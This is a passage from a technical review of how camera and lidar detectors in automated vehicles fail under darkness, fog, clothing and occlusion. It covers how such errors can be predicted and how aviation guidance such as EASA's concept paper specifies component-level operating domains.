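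Even an alteration named after a real condition can imitate it poorly. The brightness filter lowered DAVE-2's success rate in Udacity by only 8 percentage points. In a later test on other roads, the researchers changed the light in the simulated scene, and the success rate fell from 64% in normal conditions to 21% under moonlight or starlight. A filter changes every pixel by the same rule, whereas real darkness removes light unevenly and leaves some areas with no detail. The contrast filter increases contrast, so its results don't cover low-contrast scenes, such as a pedestrian in dark clothes against a dark wall.

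(The published success rate for the darkest setting, an overcast night, is 5%. That is probably a misprint for 50%, because the study lists only seven failures and its other percentages imply 14 roads.)

Training on altered images helped with simulated weather absent from the training data. SegFormer's overlap rose from 0.37 to 0.52 in fog and from 0.39 to 0.65 in rain. DAVE-2's success rate rose from 14% to 57% in fog and from 35% to 78% in snow. However, the extra training also used new scenes and roads, and both networks improved in normal conditions too. Without comparison networks trained on the same new material unaltered, it is unclear how much of the gain came from the alterations.

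### Human sight as the yardstick

An experiment with altered images needs a rule for how much alteration is fair, because no detector can find an object in an image that has been turned solid grey. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, propose basing the rule on human performance. If an alteration doesn't affect people's ability to recognise an object, it shouldn't affect the system's either.

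They needed a measure of alteration that works for any image, because the same filter can have opposite effects. Brightening a dark photograph reveals objects, and brightening an overexposed one hides them. They started from visual information fidelity (VIF), an established measure that estimates how much of the original image's visual information survives. From this they define

visual change = 0, if people cannot see the alteration or it improves the image (VIF above 1)

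visual change = 1 − VIF, otherwise

A second established measure, visual change, is used to determine whether the alteration is visible. It ranges from 0, when no visual information is lost, to 1, when all of it is lost.

About 2,000 people recruited online then looked at images for 200 milliseconds each and chose between "car" and "not car". Hu and colleagues altered the images in eight ways, checking the relevance of each against the CV-HAZOP list: contrast, brightness, defocus blur, frost, noise, image compression and two kinds of colour change. For each alteration, they looked for the visual change at which people's performance showed a statistically significant drop. With artificial frost, people's accuracy held up to a visual change of 0.84, and their answers stayed consistent with those for the unaltered images up to 0.91. People can therefore still recognise a car at a glance when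 most of the visual information has gone. The limit was much lower for random colour changes, at 0.48.

These limits become requirements. For frost, a system's accuracy must not fall over the range up to 0.84, and its answers must not become less consistent over the range up to 0.91. None of the 13 image-recognition models that Hu and colleagues checked met the requirements with 95% confidence.

That result sounds worse than it is. A person "passes" until a drop becomes statistically detectable, but a model passes only if the test can rule out any drop at all. A model whose accuracy truly didn't change would therefore fail about 95% of the time. One published example shows the problem. ResNet50, a common network, was right about 99.5% of the time on original images and 0.45 percentage points less often on noisy ones, with a standard deviation of 0.61 points for the difference. To pass, it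 would have needed

99.53% + 1.645 × 0.61% ≈ 100.5%

accuracy on the noisy images, which is impossible. Some of the other failures look real. On small, low-resolution images, accuracy fell by 2 to 5 percentage points with frost and by up to 8 with changed contrast.

Serious errors can still cause only a small drop in accuracy, because accuracy also counts correct "not car" answers. If only one image in 100 shows a car, a model that misses half the cars loses half a percentage point. Recall would have been a better measure for road safety.

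In *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, a follow-up with more people and a harder task, Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024) had 7,718 participants sort images into 16 categories under 14 alterations. They compared average accuracy over the whole range of visual change, which avoids the pass-or-fail problem. None of the 21 models matched people over that range, though newer models would probably do better. The gap was widest for blur, and vision transformers came closest to human performance. People responded almost identically to different kinds of noise, but the networks did not, so a human limit for one kind of noise can't simply be used as a network's limit.

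In both studies, participants and models had to classify what an image showed, not find a small car among other objects in traffic. The measure is also limited as a descriptor because it requires the unaltered image for comparison, which a vehicle on the road doesn't have. Shen and colleagues note that it applies only to changes in pixel values, not to geometric changes, so it can set a limit for blur or frost but not for distance. It also doesn't cover a pedestrian behind a parked car.

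### Eleven production cars by day and by night

A track test uses real light, a real camera and the car's own software. It therefore includes headlights, automatic exposure, any radar and the tracking of objects over many frames, which image studies usually leave out. But the tester sees only the car's final response. If the car doesn't brake, the detector may have missed the pedestrian, or the software may have judged that the pedestrian was not in the way.

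In a paper for a 2023 vehicle-safety conference, Hsu, in *Verification and Validation of Machine Learning Applications in Advanced Driving Assistance Systems*, analysed tests of 11 cars from model year 2020. The US road-safety agency NHTSA had supervised the tests. Each car approached an adult dummy at 40 km/h, and the testers recorded whether the driver received a collision warning. The dummy crossed from the near side, ran across from the far side, stood facing away or walked away. The testers repeated this by day, at night with low beams and at night with high beams, without street lights. Adding up the published counts for all cars gives the following warning rates:

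| Light | Pedestrian crossing | Pedestrian not crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Day | 96 of 104 (92%) | 78 of 86 (91%) |
| Night, low beams | 54 of 81 (67%) | 48 of 71 (68%) |
| Night, high beams | 79 of 96 (82%) | 80 of 95 (84%) |

On average, the cars gave warnings less often in the dark, and high beams recovered more than half of the loss. But few of the cars were close to the average. Two gave a warning in 36 of 37 runs by day and in none of 22 with low beams, while three others gave a warning in every run with low beams. The operating conditions of the first two would need to exclude "night without street lights", but those of the other three would not.

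The table also hides the effect of the pedestrian's orientation, because opposite tendencies in different cars cancel out in the total. By day, one car never warned of a crossing pedestrian (0 of 6 runs) but always warned of one who was standing or walking away (6 of 6). Another warned in 11 of 11 runs with a crossing pedestrian and in 1 of 5 with the others.

The samples for each car are small. With low beams, one car warned in 3 of 6 runs with a crossing pedestrian and 5 of 6 with a pedestrian who wasn't crossing. Hsu found no significant difference, but six runs per group are too few to detect a gap of that size. Of the 33 comparisons between crossing and not crossing, seven were significant at the 5% level, and chance alone would produce about two at most. So some of the differences are real, and there may also be real differences in cars whose results weren't significant. A crossing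 pedestrian also differs from a standing one in speed and in how long they are in the car's path, so the tests don't isolate the effect of the outline that the camera sees.

By day, the published times to collision averaged 1.1 to 1.3 seconds for crossing pedestrians and 1.6 to 1.8 seconds for those who were not crossing. A longer time to collision should mean an earlier warning, which makes sense here because a crossing pedestrian enters the car's path later. Hsu, however, concludes that the cars took longer on average to detect a pedestrian who was not crossing.

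The owner's manuals that Hsu collected contain some object-level limits. Five of the 11 cars have a stated limit on pedestrian height, such as 1 to 2 m or at least 0.8 m. Several manuals warn about partly hidden pedestrians and clothing that blends into the background. The heights are in metres rather than pixels, and none of the summarised limits specifies how much of a person may be hidden. But manufacturers evidently know that describing the weather and light doesn't cover everything that can go wrong.

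### Reflective clothing

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, varied clothing and street lighting in the same experiment. In *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, Kidd and Spivey (2025) drove three 2023 vehicle models at 40 km/h towards an adult dummy crossing the road at night. Average lighting at the crossing was 0, 10 or 20 lux. The dummy wore black, white, a reflective jacket, or black with reflective strips on the limbs and joints.

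The cars hit the dummy in 59% of 167 runs. The Subaru Forester hit it only once in 53 runs, while the Honda CR-V hit it in 84% of its runs and the Mazda CX-5 in 88%. IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) gives the average speed reductions, shown here for the Honda and the Mazda with low beams. An average below 100% means that the car hit the dummy in at least some runs.

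| Car and lighting | Black | White | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda, none | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Honda, 10 lux | 9% | 95% | 0% | 0% |
| Honda, 20 lux | 39% | 62% | 0% | 0% |
| Mazda, none | 30% | 38% | 53% | 0% |
| Mazda, 10 lux | 31% | 33% | 58% | 0% |
| Mazda, 20 lux | 84% | 32% | 62% | 0% |

Light and clothing interact. Raising the light from 0 to 20 lux nearly tripled the Mazda's speed reduction for a dummy in black but had no effect on it for a dummy in white. A limit on illumination alone or clothing alone would therefore be a poor predictor of the Mazda's behaviour.

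The most troubling result is the one for the strips. They help people recognise a pedestrian by the movement of the limbs, yet neither the Honda nor the Mazda slowed down at all for a dummy wearing them. This directly violates the principle that a system should detect whatever a person can see. Kidd and Spivey suggest that the systems may have detected separate bright segments instead of a human shape, but the cause is unknown. The result also counts against any simple contrast requirement, because bright strips on black clothing raise the contrast within the figure, and the braking got worse.

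Kidd and Spivey ran each combination of car, lighting, clothing and direction at most three times, and stopped earlier if the results were clear. They averaged about two runs per combination, or roughly four for each figure in the table. The drop from 95% to 62% for the Honda and the white dummy could be chance, and they ran no significance tests. The finding for the strips is firmer because it held at three light levels and in both crossing directions, with about 12 runs per car and no braking in any of them. If a car responded to the strips a quarter of the time, the chance of 12 failures in a row would be about 3%.

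IIHS had earlier rated the Honda's night-time performance "advanced", one level below the Forester's "superior". The dummies in those earlier tests wore black shirts and blue trousers. A good result with one outfit is evidently a poor predictor of results with other outfits.

### How much carries over to the track

Low light reduced performance in the simulators and in most, but not all, of the cars on the track. The simulators therefore predicted the direction of the effect for most cars, but not its size, which ranged from nothing to complete failure among cars of the same model year. The brightness filter would have been misleading, because its results suggested that lighting hardly matters.

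The simulation underestimated the effect of clothing. Bennaceur and colleagues found adults mostly detectable whatever they wore, but on the track, whether a car braked at all could depend on the outfit. Practitioners in *From Research to Practice* also report from experience that pedestrians are partly or entirely missed because their clothes blend into the background. None of the simulations included reflective strips, and a simulator can reproduce a failure involving them only if someone has included the material and modelled how it reflects headlights.

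Both track studies used adult dummies in clear air and in plain view, so they did not test the effects of a pedestrian's size, fog or occlusion. Vassilev and colleagues drove a real car towards stop signs and saw recognition get worse, as they expected from the simulation, but those tests were few and did not involve pedestrians. The strong simulated effect for children is probably real, because it agrees with the nuScenes data and with the height limits in owner's manuals. This agreement does not show how large the effect is for a particular car, especially as 1,000 training examples were enough to remove it in the simulator.

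## Whether the descriptors predict errors better than scene labels

Experiments can show that fog or reflective strips make a system fail. Someone writing an ODD also needs to know how well the available descriptors predict errors under ordinary conditions, and whether adding an object's height in pixels or occlusion ratio to the weather label improves the prediction. No published study seems to have tested this in full, but several come close.

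### What a fair comparison needs

A fair test would run one detector on one labelled dataset and fit the same type of model twice to predict its errors, first from scene labels alone, such as weather, time of day and road type, and then from those labels plus the finer descriptors. Any difference in the two models' scores would then come from the descriptors. A third model using only the descriptors would show whether the scene labels still add anything.

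*Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) describes two ways to include scene labels in an error model. One treats light or fog density as a continuous input, and the other fits separate models for day and night. A tester can use either, but comparing the finer descriptors with a crude scene-only model would make them look better than they are.

The tester should also hold out whole drives. Images taken a second apart show the same street and often the same parked cars, so training an error model on one image makes errors in the next easier to predict. Weather labels also repeat across images. Kuznietsov and colleagues had about 6,000 samples from nuScenes but at most 150 independent weather readings, one for each scene.

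Finally, the score should reward calibrated probabilities. An error model is calibrated if the detector really finds about 80% of the objects to which the model gives an 80% chance. A common score of this kind is log loss:

log loss = −(1/N) Σ [ y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p) ]

where p is the predicted chance of detection and y is 1 if the detector found the object and 0 if it missed it. Lower is better. A forecast of 50% costs 0.69 either way, but a forecast of 99% for an object that the detector then misses costs 4.6.

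### What an accuracy of 82.6% means

In *Identification and Explanation of Challenging Conditions for Camera-Based Object Detection*, the error model was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, and it used 15 of the 22 attributes. Its average output for RetinaNet was 0.63, so always predicting "detected" would have been right about 63% of the time. The forest was right 82.6% of the time, making about half as many mistakes.

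The results from Ponn and colleagues don't settle whether the descriptors predict errors better than scene labels. Ponn and colleagues combined object properties, such as box size, class and occlusion, with scene labels, such as rain and time of day, in one set of 15 attributes, and did not report a version with only scene labels. Kuznietsov and colleagues did not report one for their error models either.

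The data split also probably inflates the results for object-level descriptors more than for scene labels. Ponn and colleagues kept whole scenes apart when they trained the detectors, but for the error model they split the data by image, with 70% for fitting and 30% for testing. A parked car could appear in a fitting image and again in a test image a second later, with nearly the same size, orientation and occlusion. Together, these attributes can come close to identifying a particular car, which a rain label cannot do. The researchers also used test accuracy to decide whether to keep redundant attributes, which may have raised the result slightly.

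Still, leakage is unlikely to explain the whole gain of 20 percentage points. Recall varied so much with box size that box size alone must predict many of the errors.

### A label that is useful but gains no accuracy

Accuracy is a poor score for this comparison. Suppose, for illustration, that recall is 64% by day and 53% by night, and that 10% of the objects appear at night. An error model given only the day/night label will predict "detected" for every object, because the chance of detection is above one half both by day and by night. Its accuracy therefore equals the overall recall, 62.9%, the same as without the label.

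If half the objects have large boxes with a recall of 90% and the other half have small boxes with a recall of 35.8%, the overall recall is the same, 62.9%.

| What the error model knows | Accuracy | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| Only the average | 62.9% | 0.659 |
| Day or night | 62.9% | 0.657 |
| Large or small box | 77.1% | 0.489 |

Measured by log loss, the night label helps only slightly in predicting the results for single objects. Knowing the box size reduces the loss about 75 times as much. The invented gap for box size is large, but the one for night matches the 11-point gap that Ponn and colleagues found for RetinaNet. A version of their error model using only scene labels would probably have gained very little on this dataset, although the dataset's weather was mild.

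### The closest published comparisons

Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Capability Boundaries of Vehicle Perception under Adverse Weather*, compared predictions with and without information about the particular view. They added artificial fog, darkness and rain to KITTI images, each at nine intensities, for 729 combinations. At full intensity, the fog lets through about 9% of the light from a car 40 m away. For each image and combination, they asked whether a vehicle detector would reach an F1 score of 0.65.

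They made these predictions for 6,676 images from 40 drives, with three detectors:

| Information used, besides the detector and the weather setting | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Average result for other images from the drive | 66.0% |
| The image in clear weather | 74.0% |
| The clear image and results for similar images from the drive | 77.8% |
| All of these and four test results for the image itself | 82.0% |

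The baseline is stronger than an ordinary scene label because it includes the drive and the exact intensity of the fog, darkness and rain. Even so, the clear image added 8 points, which is good evidence that the same weather affects detection differently from one view to the next.

The comparison doesn't show which properties of the view matter, because a general-purpose vision network summarised each clear image in numbers that have no simple meaning. The numbers may reflect how many cars there are, how large they are or how far they hide one another. Li and colleagues also held out single images instead of whole drives, so "similar images" may include near-copies taken moments earlier. They scored yes/no decisions rather than probabilities.

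Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, meet more of the requirements but ask a slightly different question. They left a detector, YOLOv8x, unchanged and tried to improve the decision about which of its boxes to keep. Their cost counts each miss as λ false detections:

cost = λ × missed detections + false detections

The rule with the lowest expected penalty keeps a box if its probability of being real is at least 1/(1 + λ). If a miss is as bad as ten false detections, λ is 10 and the rule keeps every box with a probability of about 9.1% or more.

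Setting a separate confidence threshold for each kind of weather brought no clear gain. The penalty for errors was 0.98 to 1.03 times that with a single threshold. Setting one for each image, based on its pixels or the detector's outputs, failed tests that Taylor and colleagues had specified in advance. They also calculated that 87–91% of the advantage from choosing each image's best threshold in hindsight was due to chance. The signal that a model could learn was in properties of individual boxes, such as size, position, crowding and overlap with other boxes.

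Yet the number of misses did vary with weather and light. A threshold chosen to miss at most 20% of objects on clear days missed 28–36% at night. A scene label can therefore help predict how many objects a detector will miss without helping to decide which boxes to trust. For example, if a box with a confidence of 30% is equally likely to be real by day and by night, the same threshold is best in both, even if many more objects have a confidence below it at night.

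The study's methods are sound in several respects. Taylor and colleagues fitted their model with log loss, kept near-duplicate images together when they split the fitting data, and tested on images they had not used for fitting. But they had not yet run their full evaluation, and they did not fit the same box model with scene labels alone. Their model also covers only objects that the detector proposes a box for. Even with the confidence cut-off at 0.1%, the detector proposed no matching box for 11–18% of objects.

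### How fog can matter and add nothing to a prediction

Illustrative numbers show how large a weather effect an error model's ranking can hide. Suppose fog affects a detector only by weakening people's outlines. The detector finds 90% of people with strong outlines and 50% of people with weak ones, whatever the weather. In clear air 80% of people have strong outlines, and in fog 20% do. Recall is then

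clear air: 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50% = 82%

fog: 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 50% = 58%

Fog lowers performance by 24 percentage points. But an error model that includes the strength of the outline would gain nothing from the fog label and rank it last, because fog lowers performance by weakening the outline. Statisticians call this mediation. Fog is still harmful despite its low rank, and an operator could avoid the loss by keeping the shuttle in the depot on foggy days.

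Adee, Gansch and Liggesmeyer (2023), in *Systematic Modeling Approach for Environmental Perception Limitations in Automated Driving*, modeled such chains for a lidar detector with a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects and each effect has a table of probabilities given its causes. In their network, weather influences illumination and the condition of the road, which influence reflections, and all of these can lead to missed detections. Occlusion and truncation by the edge of the view are separate causes.

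Two experts chose the arrows, and the probabilities came from about 20,000 recorded instances, mostly from motorways near Stuttgart. The study illustrates mediation but doesn't test it, because the experts assumed that weather doesn't directly cause misses. Under that assumption, the weather label adds no information once the road condition, illumination and reflections are known. The assumption seems doubtful for lidar, because fog also scatters the laser pulses on their way to an object.

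Image and object descriptors usually account for only part of a scene label's effect on errors. Fog, for example, weakens outlines, but it may also give the whole image an appearance that was rare in training. A fair comparison should therefore report how much each set, descriptors and scene labels, improves error prediction when added to the other. It should also report the full effect of each scene label without adjusting for the descriptors, because an operator can look up the weather before a trip.

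### One object or a whole drive

Scene labels probably predict the error rate of a whole drive better than they predict errors on single objects. In the example with a recall of 64% by day and 53% by night, the label hardly helped with single objects because they vary so much in distance and visibility. Over a drive with 1,000 objects, much of that variation averages out. If the misses were independent, recall on a daytime drive would typically differ from 64% by only about 1.5 points, so the 11-point gap would separate nearly all day drives from night drives.

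Recall varies more between real drives, because the 1,000 labelled objects may be 50 cars and people that each appear in 20 images. If the detector's result were the same every time an object appeared, the typical deviation in recall would be nearly 7 points, and the recall of many day and night drives would overlap. Drives also differ in their mix of objects. Recall could be lower on a crowded shopping street by day than on an empty road at night, and an error model would need the objects' sizes and occlusion to predict that.

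For the same reason, the unit of prediction matters when comparing studies. Ponn and colleagues predicted results for single objects, while Li and colleagues predicted them for whole images, many of which contain only a few vehicles. Neither study tested whether scene labels predict the recall of an entire drive.

*LanePerf* (2025) comes closer to that level, although for lane markings instead of road users. It tests methods for estimating a lane detector's performance on groups of unlabelled images. The estimates were least accurate when the type of scene changed and most accurate when the weather changed, with time of day in between. *LanePerf* concludes that lane detection is more sensitive to scene layout and light than to weather. This doesn't quite follow, because a change could reduce performance by a large but predictable amount. The results do suggest that a weather label alone poorly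 summarises how one set of drives differs from another.

A vehicle's maker may need both kinds of prediction. An insurer or a town wants to know how often a shuttle will fail to detect someone over a winter, and the frequency of rain and darkness may give a reasonable first estimate. An engineer choosing pedestrians to add to the training data needs to know which individuals the detector misses.

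### Predicting errors while driving

Other research predicts errors from the detector's internal signals rather than from descriptors that a person could write into an ODD. Rahman, Sünderhauf and Dayoub predicted when mean average precision (mAP) across object classes would fall below a critical level in a single image (*Per-frame mAP Prediction for Continuous Performance Monitoring of Object Detection During Deployment*, 2020). The same group predicted such drops over a sliding window of images, a unit larger than an object but smaller than a drive (*Online Monitoring of Object Detection Performance During Deployment*, 2020).

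Newer monitors mainly predict missed objects. In *LFA*, Keser and Knoll (2026) combined signals from several layers of the detector to predict whether it had missed any object in an image. They report the probability that the monitor gives a higher alarm score to a random image with a miss than to a random image without one, which would be 0.5 by guessing.

| Dataset and detector | Detector's confidence scores only | Several internal layers |
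|---|---|---|
| KITTI, DETR | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| KITTI, Faster R-CNN | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| BDD100K, DETR | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| BDD100K, Faster R-CNN | 0.70 | 0.72 |

On BDD100K, which has more varied weather and light, the internal layers were barely better than the confidence scores. The most useful layer also differed between the datasets, so a monitor tuned on one may not work well on the other.

Part of this success could come from the number of objects in each image. If a detector has a 90% chance of finding each object, independently of the others, it will miss at least one object in 19% of images with 2 objects and 88% of images with 20. A monitor that only recognised busy streets would therefore score quite well. Keser and Knoll did not compare their monitor with simple descriptors such as the number of objects, brightness or typical box size, which would have been a useful test.

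Monitors can still be useful for excluding bad images. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann and Holzbach, 2026) compared a detector's internal signals with those of a general-purpose vision model and rejected images where the two diverged. Among the accepted images, recall for people rose from 64.3% to 84.5% at a false-positive rate of 5%. But these were everyday photographs, and a car cannot skip a difficult image. Using several frames in a row also helps. In *TRIM* (2026), a lidar monitor that did this predicted misses on nuScenes better than an otherwise matched monitor that used one frame.

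Leaving an ODD is different from making an error. In their survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024), Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues point out that unfamiliar inputs are not always dangerous and familiar ones are not always safe. They recommend judging a monitor by the wrong predictions it catches. A monitor that checked only the weather would have raised no alarm during one of the approaches to a stop sign that Vassilev and colleagues simulated. There was no cloud, rain or fog, but something partly obstructed the sign, and the detectors' average confidence stayed at or near zero for much of the approach.

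### Searching for errors without a fixed list

Every error model described so far depends on someone choosing the right descriptors. Error-slice discovery instead searches for groups of objects that share some property and have an unusually high error rate. *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* keeps this search close to an ODD by testing combinations of values, such as men with an occlusion ratio above 0.9, from a list that the tester sets in advance.

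In *GH-ESD*, Zhang and colleagues dropped the fixed list. Instead, a language model writes full sentences that propose reasons for failure, based partly on general knowledge and partly on descriptions of the images. A vision-language model then scores how well each object matches each sentence. The method keeps a sentence if the error rate rises with that score.

To test the method, three researchers defined 21 patterns of detection error in more than 12,000 images. Annotators matched errors to these patterns, and their work took 1,500 hours, including time on a separate image-segmentation task. The main metric is the share of the ten highest-scoring examples that belong to the pattern.

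| Errors | *GH-ESD* | Best method based on tags |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.73 | 0.63 |
| Missed detections | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| False detections | 0.64 | 0.51 |

The difference was largest for false detections, which often depend on resemblance or context. Confirmed patterns included a rubbish container that looks like a truck and a bicycle partly hidden by a person. An occlusion ratio records how much of the bicycle is hidden, but not that a person is hiding it. *GH-ESD* also needed fewer groups, with 102 sentences compared with 3,666 tag combinations.

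The method rejected "very distant cars" because the error rate did not rise consistently with the score. This is weak evidence against the strong effect of distance in the nuScenes studies, because the score reflects the model's confidence, not the distance in metres. The benchmark also replaces every error outside the researchers' patterns with a correct detection, which may have removed many ordinary misses of distant cars.

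These scores measure how well a method finds examples of known patterns, not how well the patterns predict errors on new drives. Still, there is some evidence that finding them is useful in practice. Ordinary further training raised a detector's average precision for bicycles from 27.2 to 28.6 out of 100, while training that emphasised bicycles partly hidden by people raised it to 33.6. A developer could use such a search to find descriptors to add to the list, then measure them directly.

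### Another detector, camera or city

A ranking of descriptors seems to carry over between detectors better than a numerical limit. Ponn and colleagues found the same trends in recall for all three of their camera detectors. But of the three lidar detectors that Kuznietsov and colleagues tested, PointPillars behaved differently from the other two.

Numerical limits measured for one detector may not hold for another. Li and colleagues measured the weather settings at which their three detectors each met the required F1 score, then used one detector's limits to predict another's results. The share of wrong decisions rose from 0.95% to 34.5%. The three detectors disagreed on 63% of the weather settings tested, although they processed the same images.

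Part of this comes from the fixed requirement of 0.65. The detectors scored between 0.70 and 0.78 in clear weather, so the weakest had little room to drop. Correcting for each detector's general level reduced the wrong decisions to 12.3%. But the detectors also reacted differently to the weather. In moderate fog at the darkest setting, the best detector in clear weather was the only one to fall below the requirement, scoring 0.643 while the others scored 0.663 and 0.667. An ODD that specifies a maximum fog density should therefore name the detector version used to determine it.

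There is less evidence about new places. Taylor and colleagues fitted their model on BDD100K and also tested it on DAWN, a separate set of images with fog, rain, snow and sand. Adding the detector's internal outputs for each box reduced the cost by 2.8% on BDD100K but only 0.5% on DAWN. In DAWN's fog, the model gave some boxes a 9.1% chance of being real, but 17% of them were. Li and colleagues leave open whether their limits hold on new routes or in natural weather. None of these studies changed only the camera, so it is unknown how well an error model based on pixel height would work with a new lens, even with the height recalculated.

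The descriptors don't explain all of the error. For 17.4% of objects, Ponn and colleagues' model wrongly predicted whether the detector would find them, but that figure doesn't measure how much is unpredictable. If the model gives each of ten pedestrians a 60% chance of being detected and the detector finds six, its probabilities are perfectly calibrated, yet four of its predictions count as wrong. Part of the 17.4% may also come from coarse labels, such as occlusion recorded in only four steps, or from missing descriptors, such as contrast.

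A detector normally gives the same output for the same image, so any apparent randomness in its results must come from image details that the descriptors leave out. Ponn and colleagues mention an extreme case in which an attacker changes a few pixels and the detector misses an object that looks unchanged to a person. Every descriptor in their model would stay the same, so the predicted chance of detection would too.

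## Specifications written for the learned component in aviation and road vehicles

A limit on blur or pixel height does not fit well in the ODD of a whole vehicle, because it concerns only the detector and the software around it. Aviation engineers have begun to write a separate, more detailed ODD for those components. The most developed guidance comes from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which published the second issue of its *Concept Paper: guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* in March 2024.

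### One domain for the system, another for the learned part

EASA distinguishes an AI-based system, such as a landing aid, from the "AI/ML constituent" inside it, which consists of one or more learned models and the software that prepares their input and processes their output. EASA calls the system's operating conditions the operational domain and uses "ODD" only for the constituent's. In SAE's terms both are ODDs, one at system level and one at component level, because both describe the conditions engineers designed for.

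EASA has two because it considers a system-level ODD too coarse for choosing training data. Such an ODD may specify daylight and a maximum altitude, but the people collecting the images also need to know how dark or shaky an image may be.

The central objective, DA-03, requires an applicant to define the parameters of the component-level ODD and trace them to the corresponding parameters of the system-level ODD, where these exist. In a note, EASA gives examples of parameters that a developer may have to add, including the image-level descriptors "brightness, contrast characteristics of a camera, level of blur coming from vibrations". The note gives no formulas or limits for these descriptors and doesn't mention an object's size or occlusion.

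A parameter's range may be narrower for the component than for the whole system, for example with stricter weather limits, so that the model operates only where it performs well enough. Occasionally it may be wider, if training on a wider range improves the model. One parameter's range may also depend on the value of another. EASA suggests that developers could stop revising the ranges once the model meets its performance requirements.

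This connects the limits to measured performance, but it also lets a developer raise a score by shrinking the domain. Excluding the darkest tenth of the images, for example, will probably raise recall even though the detector is no better. Conditions inside the system-level ODD but outside the component-level one therefore need as much attention as the score. Either another function has to cover them or the system-level ODD has to shrink too.

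EASA proposes that experts in the system and in the learned component review the parameters, ranges and dependencies to validate them. This review relies on the experts' judgement and doesn't require an experiment testing whether each parameter predicts the model's errors.

### Checking whether the data cover the domain

Other objectives require the applicant to collect data in line with the component-level ODD and to verify that the data are complete and representative. One way EASA suggests to check completeness is to divide each parameter's range into bands, which splits the domain into boxes, and count the data points in each box. To check representativeness, a developer can use standard statistical tests to compare the distribution of a simple quantity, such as image brightness, with the expected distribution.

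EASA warns that such parameters alone might be "too shallow" for images, because nobody can codify every possible background. For example, training images could match the expected brightness but include no pedestrian in front of a hedge.

The test data must also share no data points with the training data. Taken literally, this rule would allow one video frame in the training set and the next in the test set. Holding out whole flights or drives would be safer, and a fair test of an error model requires it.

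EASA's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), the final report of a two-year research project, shows how hard it is in practice to check data for completeness and representativeness. The researchers, from Airbus Protect and two French partners, identified more than fifteen factors that influence them. They tried academic and industrial methods on tables of numbers, images and speech. None could isolate even some of the factors, and all needed rigorous expert analysis. The researchers also distinguished disturbances at pixel, object and scene level, and suggested that these levels could be linked to the definition of the ODD.

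*Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) criticises a different gap, EASA's limited guidance on deriving a component-level ODD from system-level assumptions. EASA expects industry standards to supply the parameters, but the main standard has taken years to write. The American and European committees responsible for it were aiming to publish it in June 2026, according to their presentation *ARP6983 / ED-324* (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025).

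The 2024 concept paper isn't binding and covers only systems in which a person can intervene in every decision or action. A driverless car would belong to EASA's next category, level 3. *EASA's Approach to Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (EASA, 2026) lists two newer documents, a proposal for detailed specifications on trustworthy AI from November 2025 and a proposed third issue of the concept paper from June 2026. EASA wrote the specifications in response to the European Union's AI Act and wants them to allow AI into more areas of aviation later. In September, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported that the agency was moving towards requirements for each area of aviation.

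### Starting from data instead of scenarios

In *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (2023), Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, members of the committees writing the industry standard, set out its basic ideas. They contrast their approach with that of the car industry, where engineers usually develop an ODD from scenarios, such as a pedestrian crossing at a junction in the rain. They start instead from the data that a learned model may receive and ask which of them it must process correctly.

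They divide the parameters into three groups: the environment, the operation of the aircraft, and the health of its systems. They put brightness, contrast and blur in the environmental group, which they define as variables outside the aircraft. That placement is doubtful, because exposure settings and vibration affect all three properties. EASA more accurately describes these properties as parameters linked to the sensor.

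The worked example is a learned function for take-off with only two parameters, altitude and speed. Speed is given as a Mach number, the ratio of the aircraft's speed to the speed of sound.

| Level | Mach number | Altitude |
|---|---|---|
| Learned function, as specified | 0 to 0.4 | −1,300 to 15,000 ft |
| The model inside it | 0 to 0.4 | 0 to 15,000 ft |
| Learned function, as later operated | 0 to 0.5 | −1,300 to 15,000 ft |

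The model doesn't cover airfields below sea level because there were too few data from them to train it. At those airfields, the surrounding software has to detect that the model doesn't apply and switch to something else. The last row shows a mistake in the specification, which didn't account for heavy cargo aircraft even though they often exceed Mach 0.4 during take-off.

Kaakai and colleagues then sort data by their position in the domain. An "edge case" has one parameter at its limit, and an "outlier" is outside the domain. The most useful category for road vehicles is "novelty", which covers data that are inside the domain as written but would be outside it if the list of parameters were complete. In the example, the list omits air temperature, so on a warm day the model can respond wrongly to a speed and altitude that look ordinary.

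If a detector's ODD specifies brightness and distance but not occlusion, a half-hidden child is novelty data in this sense. Checks on brightness and distance would not raise an alarm, because both are within limits. Kaakai and colleagues point out that novelty may be undetectable in operation, because developers would have included the relevant parameter if the system could detect it. They therefore focus on finding the parameters during development.

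This argument for a longer list of descriptors is good but conceptual. The limits in the example are illustrative, and Kaakai and colleagues expect validation to come largely from committee agreement and, eventually, regulators' endorsement. They report no test of whether describing a domain this way reduces errors.

### From a winter afternoon to 20 pixels

A French group applied a draft of the standard to a ground-based system for detecting intruding drones (Belcaid, Bonnafous and colleagues, 2024, *Certified ML Object Detection for Surveillance Missions*). A radar finds moving objects, and a camera checks whether they are drones. The camera system must detect objects at least 0.5 m in size up to 800 m away and respond within 50 milliseconds.

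Domain experts first wrote operational scenarios using terms from ISO 34503, which groups them under scenery, environmental conditions and dynamic elements. One scenario is set at 2 pm on a clear winter day in a European town with low buildings. A drone 50 cm wide is 450 m away and approaching from the left at 1 m/s, with the sun in the image. The group turned the scenarios into limits for the system, then projected these onto the image to get limits for the detector. They list the two sets separately, so the pairing in this table is a likely reading.

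| System-level ODD | Component-level ODD |
|---|---|
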